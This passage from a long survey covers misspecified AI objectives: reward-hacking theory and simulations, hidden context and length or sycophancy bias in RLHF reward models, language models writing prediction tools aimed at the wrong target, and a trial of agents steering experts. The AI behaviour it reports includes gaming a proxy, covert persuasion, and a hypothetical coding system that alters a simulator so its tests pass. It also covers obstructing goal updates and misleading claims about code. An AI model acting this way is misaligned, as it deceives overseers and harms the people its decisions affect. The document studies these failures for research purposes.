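At first the system makes good trades. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, which the system can free by lowering diversity from 7 to about 6.8. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the site reaches the highest true value the budget allows. Every trade after that does harm, and the last ones do the most. Between the third and fourth rows, the system gives up all the remaining diversity to gain 0.07 of revenue. An operator who watched only the objective would see it improve from start to finish.

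The floor of zero limits the damage in this example. Theorem 2 covers cases where attributes can fall much further. It requires that, for any level of value, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than that level. (Mathematically, the set of possible states with at least that value is compact.) When this condition holds, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push true value down to any chosen level, provided that a missing attribute has a low enough floor. Otherwise, there is no such guarantee. Roughly, the condition holds when each attribute matters less and less, relative to its cost, as it increases. A better algorithm does not help, because the result applies to every method of optimisation.

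### Objectives that stop working once a system pursues them

In simulations, stronger optimisation of a flawed objective can also do more harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained models of different sizes on nine flawed objectives in four simulated settings. In one setting, the model controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small models learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the motorway. Larger models stopped their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars could not complete their journeys.

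Five of the nine objectives led to worse results on the true goal. In four of those five, performance dropped suddenly once the model reached a certain size. One of the four, for managing an epidemic, included health and the economy but ignored political cost. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both infections and average restrictions low, but people might not have accepted strict rules while few were visibly ill.

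Average speed is a natural choice because, when people drive normally, faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true goal in the situations that arise under some existing behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimises that proxy and does worse on the true goal than the existing behaviour did. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation provides little information about what happens when someone does.

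They also derive a limit on how badly things can go if the system stays close to existing behaviour. If r is the correlation:

gain on true goal ≥ (1 / r) × (gain on proxy − √((1 − r²) × distance))

Both gains are in standard deviations. The distance measures how much more often the system enters particular situations than before. If it now spends all its time in situations that used to make up half of the total, in the same proportions as before, the distance is 1. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If those situations used to make up only one twenty-sixth of the total, the distance is 25, and even with a proxy gain of 2, the formula allows a true loss of up to 1.25. If the system enters situations that never arose before, the formula gives no guarantee.

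Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by penalising distance during training. The table shows scores on the true goal, with traffic and insulin scores in thousands. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Simulation and flaw in the objective | Existing behaviour | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy optimised with penalty | True goal optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: rewards average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
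| Epidemic: ignores political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin: puts saving money first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Optimising the flawed objective without the penalty made traffic about 25 times worse than ordinary driving, while optimising it with the penalty improved traffic. In the epidemic, the penalty prevented the harm but achieved little of the possible benefit. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that worked best on the true goal, and a designer who cannot measure that goal would have to choose the strength in some other way.

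### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers would have to provide to keep a very capable system safe. They study objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about. These are attractive because a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. Their main result depends on several conditions:

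- The designers fix the objective in advance, and the system knows its environment well enough to find the best action for that objective.
- Optimising an arbitrary goal would leave people far worse off than they are today.
- Any particular outcome is unlikely to be achievable, and the designers do not know beforehand which ones will be.
- Knowing how good one outcome is provides no information about how good another is, or about which outcomes the system can achieve.

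Under these conditions, a safe objective needs at least K / p bits of information about what people want. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. K grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If safety means a value of at least 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, K is about 4 bits. The objective then needs about 4 million bits if p is one in a million, and about 4 trillion if p is one in a trillion. In effect, the designers have to list enough acceptable outcomes that the system can achieve at least one of them.

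In a hypothetical case, an electricity company rewards a coding system for reducing power cuts and for writing software that passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The company now has fewer small power cuts and a much higher risk of a catastrophic one.

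A system that made random changes would be unlikely to do this, because the company would reject its code. Both the danger and the benefit come from the system's competence. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a little information about people's wishes can produce an objective that is better than having no useful system, as long as something limits how hard the system optimises. They call this Goldilocks' Law. In the earlier website example, a system that stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have raised true value from 16 to 20. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it.

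*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures catastrophe by how much of the existing benefit a system destroys. It compares the system's results with two reference points: what would happen if nobody used the system, and a simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. If the website would have stayed at 16 without the system, and the second reference point is zero on every attribute, a fall to 14.1 destroys about 12 per cent of the benefit, which is harmful but hardly catastrophic. An early version of the paper measured catastrophe partly against what a highly competent system would achieve with a goal unrelated to human wishes. The researchers now consider this a mistake because it relies on assumptions about what such a system would do.

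### Where the comparison with scoring tools breaks down

Scoring tools choose among very few actions, which limits the harm each decision can do. At worst, a bail score leads a court to jail the wrong people, and a care-management score gives places to the patients who benefit least. Once a model predicts medical costs perfectly, more computing power cannot make its ranking worse. These limited losses can still add up when scores cover millions of people. The traffic system had no such limit in practice, because it could find actions that human drivers almost never take.

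Many faults in scoring tools are also unrelated to optimisation. A thin credit file lacks information however strongly a lender optimises. Asthma looked protective because doctors had treated asthma patients well, and jailed defendants have no recorded outcomes under any model. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the care-management study as an example of real-world harm from reward hacking, but it fits their definition poorly. Black patients already cost less than equally ill white patients before any optimisation, and the study did not test whether the score did worse than what hospitals had used before.

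The comparison works best where better prediction can make decisions worse, as when a credit score leaves out the borrower's welfare or a tool uses arrests to measure crime. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat unfair algorithms in general as alignment problems. That is reasonable in the broad sense that the tool's goal differs from what people want, but the failures need different repairs. Restraining the traffic system solved much of its problem, but restraint would not supply the data missing from a thin credit file.

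### Are the theorems too pessimistic?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on assuming that the system never stops optimising and that its objective leaves some attributes out entirely. If the objective in the website example gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight instead of ignoring them, the system would settle at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a true value of 19. Any weight above one seventh of the proper weight would leave the site better off than at the start. An objective that includes every important attribute with roughly estimated weights can therefore be much safer than one that measures only half of them, however precisely.

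Whether optimisation does harm also depends on the starting point. If a site began at (1, 1, 1, 1), with most of its budget unused, its true value would be 4, and optimising revenue and engagement alone would still raise it to 14.1. The harm in the original example comes from taking resources away from things that were already going well.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report a similar objection by Neth, who argued that objectives can be simpler than human values and still respond to every attribute. They reply that some such objectives are also catastrophic. In one of their examples, a system controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. A system that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash. This proves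 that a single error can be disastrous, but not that most errors are. If the system had wrongly valued the crash at 0.8, it would still have chosen the best state.

An objective can also fail by rewarding a useful step along the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which reaching the real goal brings a large reward, followed by a very long time without one. If the objective gives an intermediate step even a twentieth of that reward for as long as the system stays there, the system earns the most reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

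The information result also depends on strong assumptions. Its main theorem assumes that people's judgements of one outcome don't carry over to similar ones, though Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that they do. They extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes and argue that the amount of information required can still be enormous. However, if the system could almost always achieve some outcome within one broad group, p would be close to 1 and only a few bits would be required. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether acceptable outcomes form broad groups that are easy to reach.

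As Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, most known cases of reward hacking have been mild, and designers could usually fix them by changing the objective. The boat harmed nobody, and four of the nine objectives that Pan and colleagues tested did not reduce performance on the true goal. However, designers can repair a fault once they have seen it but cannot list every fault in advance, and the sudden drops in the simulations came with little warning. Most of the mild cases come from games and simulations, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, so they are weak evidence about a system that runs a power grid. The theorems show what can happen under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions hold.

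### Limiting side effects and updating the objective

One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything that its objective leaves out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, any gain on a suitable objective is then also a gain in true value. But the website at (1, 1, 7, 7) has already used its whole budget. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the system cannot raise the sum of revenue and engagement, so the restriction prevents harm but also prevents any improvement, and true value stays at 16.

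It is also hard to apply outside a model, because designers would have to protect attributes they have not thought of. Researchers therefore often penalise any change from what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that this rule can be wrong. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, the robot should break the vase, unless perhaps the patients consider it sacred.

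The other remedy is to change the objective as circumstances change. The website's designers could reward revenue and engagement until the site reached (5, 5, 5, 5), then stop the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates can guarantee improvement if each new objective contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This requires that the system does not waste resources and that it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

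Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model. At each step, the objective contains the attribute that matters most relative to the resources it uses and the one that matters least, and the system keeps the rest unchanged. In the website example, the system could first trade revenue against diversity, which leads to (5, 1, 5, 7) and a value of 18. It could then trade engagement against well-being to reach (5, 5, 5, 5) and a value of 20.

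Marklund and colleagues also favour updating, and suggest that a system could ask its designers about outcomes it is unsure of. All of these methods need people to notice a problem and act on it in time. Changes to Britain's liver scheme have been slow, even though the scheme did not resist them. A system may do better on a fixed goal if it prevents people from changing that goal, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that designers must make sure the system cannot obstruct updates.

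## AI systems that learn or choose the target themselves

In the boat-racing and traffic systems, a person wrote the goal. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so chatbot developers collect people's judgements of answers and train a model to predict those judgements. People also now ask language models to write prediction tools, and often leave the language model to decide what the tool should predict. In both cases, an important factor can be left out without anyone deciding to omit it.

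### How choices become a reward

To train a chatbot on human judgements, a developer shows raters a question with two answers and records which answer they prefer. A reward model then assigns every answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

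chance that a rater prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If 60 per cent of raters choose A, the best-fitting scores differ by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If 90 per cent choose A, they differ by about 2.2.

The reward model receives the question, the answers and the choice, but usually nothing about who made the choice, how much money they have or how they understood the instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They imagine a company whose chatbot helps American school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit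 slightly, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

### Counting votes instead of benefits

Suppose 60 per cent of raters gain 1 from answer A, 40 per cent lose 10 from it, and answer B has no effect on anyone. The average benefit is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 for A and 0 for B. But 60 per cent of raters choose A, so the reward model gives A the higher score.

A choice shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much. If the 40 per cent lost only 1, they would make the same choices, but A's average benefit would then be +0.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such comparisons to rank answers correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

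They also prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the standard method's reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons an answer wins. Adding an answer C that everyone finds slightly worse than B shows how this can differ from a simple majority vote.

| Answer | Benefit to 60% of raters | Benefit to 40% of raters | Average benefit | Average share of comparisons won |
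|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −10 | −3.4 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 20% |

B now comes first because it wins every comparison with C. This is the right result, but only because the developer happened to include a poor answer. A still ranks far above C, even though A does much more harm on average.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 per cent falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's share drops to 40 per cent and C's rises to 50 per cent, which puts A first again.

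Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the ranking generally matches the average benefits. The ranking can go wrong when the context matters much more for some answers than for others, as income does for the grant. A developer who pools everyone's choices has adopted a voting rule, probably without knowing it. Counting votes is not always worse than averaging benefits, since a method that gave full weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme wishes dominate.

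### Scoring disagreement as well as quality

To remedy this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model estimates an average and a standard deviation. For instance, if answer A has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, and answer B is always worth 0, about 60 per cent of raters will prefer A. A cautious developer can instead rank answers by their score at the 1st percentile, which is about −8.3 for A and 0 for B, and this puts B first.

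They tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The combined data given to the reward model did not include which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. One was a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

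| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the bottom of the estimated range, which penalises responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Estimating the range did not help by itself. The rows for the new method give results for the version that divides scores into categories. The version that uses an average and a standard deviation improved less, to 20.3 per cent.

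Developers can also use the method to check for missing information, because it estimates how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explain. In the second version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined.

The experiment measured which responses the reward models preferred, but the researchers did not train a chatbot with those models. In this dataset, a developer could also have trained a separate model for each instruction. The new method is more useful when nobody recorded the difference, for example because raters understood the same instruction in different ways.

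However, caution is not always the right response to disagreement. Suppose information about the Pell Grant is worth 10 to the 20 per cent of students who are poor and −1 to everyone else, while other content is worth 0. The information has an average benefit of 1.2, but it loses the vote. It also loses under the cautious ranking, because the bottom of its range is below zero. The method can show that people disagree about the grant, but someone still has to find out why.

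### Long answers and flattering ones

A reward model can go wrong even if all raters want the same thing. Good answers are often long, so length helps predict which answer a rater will choose. If the model measures the quality of the content imperfectly, length gets credit for some of the quality the measure misses. This is omitted-variable bias, and it matters here because the chatbot can change the length of its answers.

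*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a learned reward can favor length in a simulation where people care only about content, but a common cause improves content and makes answers longer. An ordinary regression gave length a weight of about 0.53, so a chatbot could add two units of padding and gain 1.06 in reward without improving the answer. A causal correction first removes the part of both the content measure and the preferences that length can predict. It reduced the weight on length to about zero.

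That was the correct answer because length had no value of its own in the simulation. Real answers are sometimes longer because they include a useful explanation, so a correction that removes everything associated with length may also remove some of the quality.

Other methods build the correction into training. *CoLD* (2025) deals with reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. It trains two models together, penalising the first if its scores correlate with length and using the second to capture the part of the score that does. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) aims to cover many irrelevant features at once by requiring that a score stay the same when only an irrelevant feature changes.

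The measured results are mixed. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested reward models on responses that begin with a sycophantic phrase, one that agrees with the user regardless of the truth. A standard reward model's performance fell by 11.4 points, and by 5.8 points on data unlike its training data. Performance fell much less with the paper's method, which separates information that should affect the reward from information that should not.

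*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports less encouraging results from applying a length correction to several reward models and testing them on new data. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44 in one model and did not change significantly in two others. Such a correlation does not prove bias, since the longer answers may have been better, but the correction was supposed to reduce it. A correction that works on familiar data may therefore fail on the new answers a chatbot produces after being trained to earn a high reward.

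### Code that fits the request but misses its purpose

Language models can also overlook the purpose of a task when they write a prediction tool themselves. Zhang and Coston gave GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, a description of records from a child-protection hotline and asked it for a model that predicts whether a child will be re-referred, meaning reported again within six months. They explained that the predictions would inform decisions about which reports to investigate.

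GPT-6 Astra followed the literal request and wrote code that predicts re-referral under past decisions, but the hotline's staff need to know the risk if no one investigates. The explanation with the code included this difference, but the code didn't account for it.

Zhang and Coston tested how often this happens with 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Besides child protection, they used two other settings:

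- Healthcare: the task was to predict the medical costs of patients without a care-management programme, using synthetic data released by Obermeyer's team.
- Employment: the task was to predict people's earnings without job training, using data from a well-known American training experiment and a comparison group.

Each request described the data and included ten sample rows. The researchers varied how much guidance they added and sent each version to each model 30 times per dataset. They counted code as correct if it used a suitable method, such as training only on people who had not received the intervention, or including the past decision as a feature and setting it to "no intervention" when making predictions. An AI judge scored the code without running it. In the main check, its scores matched one researcher's on 104 of the 105 responses from newer models.

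The table shows the percentage of responses with correct code.

| Guidance in the request | Older models: child protection | Older: healthcare | Older: employment | Newer models: child protection | Newer: healthcare | Newer: employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Context: how the score will be used, and that the intervention may change outcomes | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
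| Context and a brief mention of the target | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Context and a full definition of the target | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Target in mathematical notation and the assumption it requires | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Instruction to train only on untreated cases | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Notation, assumption and instruction | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

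Without a hint, the newer models did much better than the older ones in two settings but still almost always failed in healthcare. The newer models' results also varied widely in child protection, where Claude Opus 5.5 wrote correct code in 24 of 30 responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, and the other three newer models in a combined 3 of 90.

The high rate on the employment dataset may overstate what the models can do with unfamiliar data. Causal inference researchers have studied it for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect that this work was in the models' training data. Zhang and Coston renamed variables and slightly altered the numbers, but some responses still included the source of a dataset or related research.

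### Noticing the problem without fixing it

Many responses mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes but did not correct for this in the code. When newer models received no hint, this was true of 57 per cent of their responses in child protection, 40 per cent in healthcare and 14 per cent in employment.

Most of these responses in child protection (63 of 86) also warned that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention, but only 25 of 60 did in healthcare. A careful reader of the explanation could therefore often have caught the mistake, but someone who only ran the code would have had no warning.

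With a few sentences of context, the newer models almost always wrote correct code. This is encouraging, but an analyst who knows to write those sentences has already noticed most of the problem. In child protection, the added context was that screening "may have protective effects" and that the finished tool should not ask for the screening decision. Without this hint, the description of the data still mentioned that investigated families were referred to services, but the model had to work out why that mattered.

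Correct code can also rest on a false assumption. As in the asthma example, training on untreated cases fails if the staff had unrecorded reasons for deciding whom to treat. When Zhang and Coston told the models to train only on untreated cases, 21 per cent of responses from the newer models and 2 per cent from the older ones mentioned any assumption the method requires. The scoring did not cover whether the assumption was plausible.

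Outright false claims were less common. When given context but no instructions on method, the older models misleadingly claimed to estimate the right target in 8.1 per cent of responses, usually when their code did not. The newer models did so in 0.15 per cent. Some older models also declined the task. In the child-protection task, 44 responses, 43 of them from GPT-5.6 Sol, refused to rank individual children and raised concerns about doing so.

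### Do experts notice what the agent chose?

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomized trial of how much an AI agent influences experts' choice of target. In the trial, 50 people with experience in causal analysis worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

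*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the task's five decisions and the two defensible options for each. For instance, participants could measure the programme's success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating costs. For each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent was told to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

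On the four decisions about the analysis, participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. Zhang and Coston note that the figure was 92 per cent for the choice of outcome measure. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the recommendation mostly through the earlier decisions.

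Some of this deference may not be worrying. If two options are equally good, accepting a colleague's suggestion is reasonable, and many participants probably had no opinion beforehand. Cornelißen reports that in 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position. However, participants who already had a view switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed.

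Participants' accounts rarely revealed the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who asked them how they had chosen the outcome measure would probably have heard a sensible argument without learning that it came from the agent.

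The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants were new to farming. The agent was also instructed to take a side, but agents favour some options even without such instructions. Cornelißen reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If many teams use the same agent, their analyses may agree only because the agent made the same choices each time.

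This consistency may not hold across models or requests. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varied the language model and the wording of the request, and found that AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions. When the data are inconclusive, the answer could therefore depend on which agent is used.

Neither option in the farming trial was wrong, so the trial does not show whether people also follow an agent towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that tested this with 233 people making everyday financial and emotional decisions. Advisers with a secret goal of promoting an inferior option multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly 5 to 8. Most people still called these advisers helpful. The participants were not experts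 checking work in their own field, and experts might have resisted better.

Evidence on whether expertise helps is limited. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data-science test with an AI agent. Participants who delegated more work completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. In the farming trial, neither experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The two findings are compatible if experts are better at spotting errors than at questioning a choice that looks reasonable.

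### From a missing hint to a finished tool

Together, the two main studies suggest how a competent analyst could accept a tool with the wrong target. The analyst asks for a model that predicts re-referral and doesn't mention past decisions. The agent writes working code that predicts the recorded outcome, and the analyst accepts it because that target seems reasonable. Claude Opus 4.8, which the analysts in the farming trial used, was also one of the six older models that never wrote correct code for child protection or healthcare without a hint.

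Nobody has tested this whole sequence. Zhang and Coston examined code that no analyst reviewed, and Herdağdelen and colleagues studied choices between defensible options. An expert in causal analysis might well accept an unusual measure of crop yield but reject a model trained on the wrong cases, so multiplying the failure rate from one study by the 86 per cent from the other would be meaningless. To test the sequence directly, researchers could give analysts an agent and a request without hints, then count how many approve a tool with the wrong target.

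Working without the agent could be worse. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. An analyst can keep much of this benefit by deciding on the target before asking for code. Zhang and Coston recommend stating in the request what the tool should predict, which past decisions affected the outcomes and which cases to train on. Cornelißen reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest having agents present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first.

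Neither study tested whether a model would recognise a bad proxy. In the healthcare setting, Zhang and Coston chose medical cost as the outcome themselves, and they acknowledge that it measures need imperfectly. A model's response could therefore handle past decisions correctly and still reproduce the racial bias of the care-management score. To test the choice of proxy, researchers could give a model both costs and health records, tell it that a hospital wants to find the patients with the greatest need, and let it choose the label.

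## Tests that find a left-out factor and tests that miss it

Whether a person or a language model chose a tool's target, somebody else may have to discover what the target leaves out. This is hard because faulty tools often pass routine checks. The table shows how six of the failures described earlier were discovered.

| Failure | Who found it | What they could examine | Routine check the tool passed |
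|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia models rated asthma as protective | Researchers comparing models before use | Patient records and a second model with readable rules | Ranking accuracy |
| Epic's sepsis score followed doctors' suspicions | Researchers at a hospital that used it | Scores and doctors' orders, with times | The developer's own accuracy test |
| Care-management score underrated Black patients' illness | University researchers | Features, scores, costs and medical records | Accurate cost predictions for both groups |
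| COMPAS gave Black defendants more false alarms | Journalists | Scores and arrest records | Similar rearrest rates among people scored higher risk |
| Liver score gave cancer patients too little priority | Transplant doctors and researchers | The score, calculated for invented patients | Each of its models looked reasonable on its own |
| Liver score ignored benefits after five years | A patient group | A description of the proposed score | Fewer early deaths on the waiting list |

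In most of these cases, the people who found the fault used information that the routine check did not include, such as the times of doctors' orders or blood test results.

### Four checks that can miss an omission

Developers usually test how well a model predicts the label in data held back from training. The same past treatment, missing outcomes and measurement errors affect both the training data and the held-back data, so a model that reproduces those errors will look accurate. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, warns that a tool can pass such tests when it predicts its label well but the intended outcome badly.

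Reviewing the list of features is also unreliable. Public information about the liver score prominently lists its donor and patient features, but the five-year limit is in the target variable. Narayanan and colleagues write that they can identify the problem with a tool if they are shown its target variable. A feature list can still expose some faults. For example, the inputs to Epic's sepsis model included antibiotics, which was reason to ask whether the model relied on doctors already suspecting sepsis. But reading the definition of the target variable takes no longer than reading the feature list, and the definition was enough for a patient group to object to the five-year limit in 2015.

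Monitoring the features after launch has a similar weakness. Banks may wait weeks to learn which card payments were fraudulent, so in the meantime they check whether the incoming data still look normal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated this with about 590,000 transactions. The monitoring detected every simulated change in the features but missed changes in their relationship to fraud when the features themselves stayed the same.

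The fourth check compares error rates between groups. It fails if the label means something different in each group. Coston's example is a British welfare tool meant to find fraud. Its label was any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes.

Suppose a tool of this kind scores two groups of 100 claimants, and 20 claims in each group are inaccurate. In the first group, 15 are fraudulent and 5 are honest mistakes. In the second group, whose forms are more complicated, 5 are fraudulent and 15 are honest mistakes. In each group, the tool flags four fifths of the fraudulent claims, four fifths of the honest mistakes, and 8 of the 80 accurate claims.

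| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate claims that the tool misses | 20% | 20% |
| Accurate claims that it flags | 10% | 10% |
| Honest claimants whom it flags | 12 of 85 (14%) | 20 of 95 (21%) |

An auditor using the label would find equal error rates, even though honest people in the second group are 1.5 times as likely to face an investigation.

### Comparing people with equal scores

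If a score measures need, people with equal scores should have about the same need, whatever their group. An auditor can check this with outcomes the developers did not train on, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores.

Using several outcomes helps because each may have its own bias. A count of diagnoses understates illness among people who rarely see a doctor. A blood test measures illness more directly, but only for people who have had one. If both measures show a difference in the same direction, an error in one of them is less likely to explain it.

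The comparison must be between people with the same score, because averages over everyone above a threshold can mislead. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank that approves anyone who is at least 90 per cent likely to repay. White applicants have either a 95 or a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 per cent chance. The bank applies the same rule to everyone, but its Black borrowers repay more often. An auditor who compared only average repayment rates would wrongly conclude that the bank had set a higher standard for Black applicants.

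Past treatment can also cause the test to miss a left-out factor. Asthma patients did well after intensive care, so comparing death rates among patients with equal scores would not have revealed the omission. An auditor would have needed a measure of how ill patients were when they arrived.

### Changing one fact about an invented patient

Another test requires no outcome data. The auditor invents a person, calculates their score, changes one fact about them and recalculates it. If the score moves in a direction that experts consider wrong, the model may be missing an important factor.

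*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) tested the British liver score in this way. The researchers had reason to suspect the score because patients with cancer were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list through death or deterioration. When the researchers added cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease, the patients' chance of an offer fell because the score predicted that they would live longer without a transplant. The relative effect on predicted survival was 2.08 for a small cancer and 1.49 for a large one, where 1 would mean no effect.

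Inspecting the coefficients would not have revealed this, because patients with and without cancer have separate models. A test that changes a single fact does not require statistical training. For example, a 31-year-old patient used a public web calculator to discover how the liver score treated young people.

*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) used invented patients to test models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. In one dataset of 21,139 cases, 13.2 per cent of patients died. An ordinary test uses only 10 to 15 per cent of such a dataset, so it includes few examples of any one emergency. With doctors' guidance, the researchers generated patients whose condition was critical or quickly getting worse, including cases that varied one attribute. The models failed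 to recognise 66 per cent of the injuries. Models that predict five-year survival from breast and lung cancer had similar weaknesses.

One likely reason is that the training data contained too few severe cases. Treatment may be another, since intensive care doctors respond quickly to dangerous readings, which saves some patients.

As the asthma case showed, a score that moves the wrong way may still be an accurate forecast, but it is unsafe to use for a decision that would change patients' care. The invented person also has to be plausible. If an auditor changes one blood result and leaves everything else normal, the combination may never occur in a real patient.

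The care-management score would probably have passed a single-fact test. Adding a chronic condition should raise both a patient's need and the predicted cost, so the score would have moved in the right direction. The auditor could not have changed the patient's race, because race was not one of the score's inputs.

### Does the score predict something it shouldn't?

Coston's test starts from an outcome that the score should not predict. For instance, a law school might want a score that predicts success in its courses, but worry that the score mainly predicts race. The score has discriminant validity if it predicts acceptable measures of success better than it predicts race. It may still be correlated with race, since race and success may be correlated.

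The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the score predicts the unacceptable outcome at least as well as an acceptable one. With several acceptable outcomes, the test has four steps:

1. Turn the score into a probability for each outcome separately, using people set aside for this purpose.
2. For each person and outcome, calculate a loss that measures how far the probability was from what happened. One common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.
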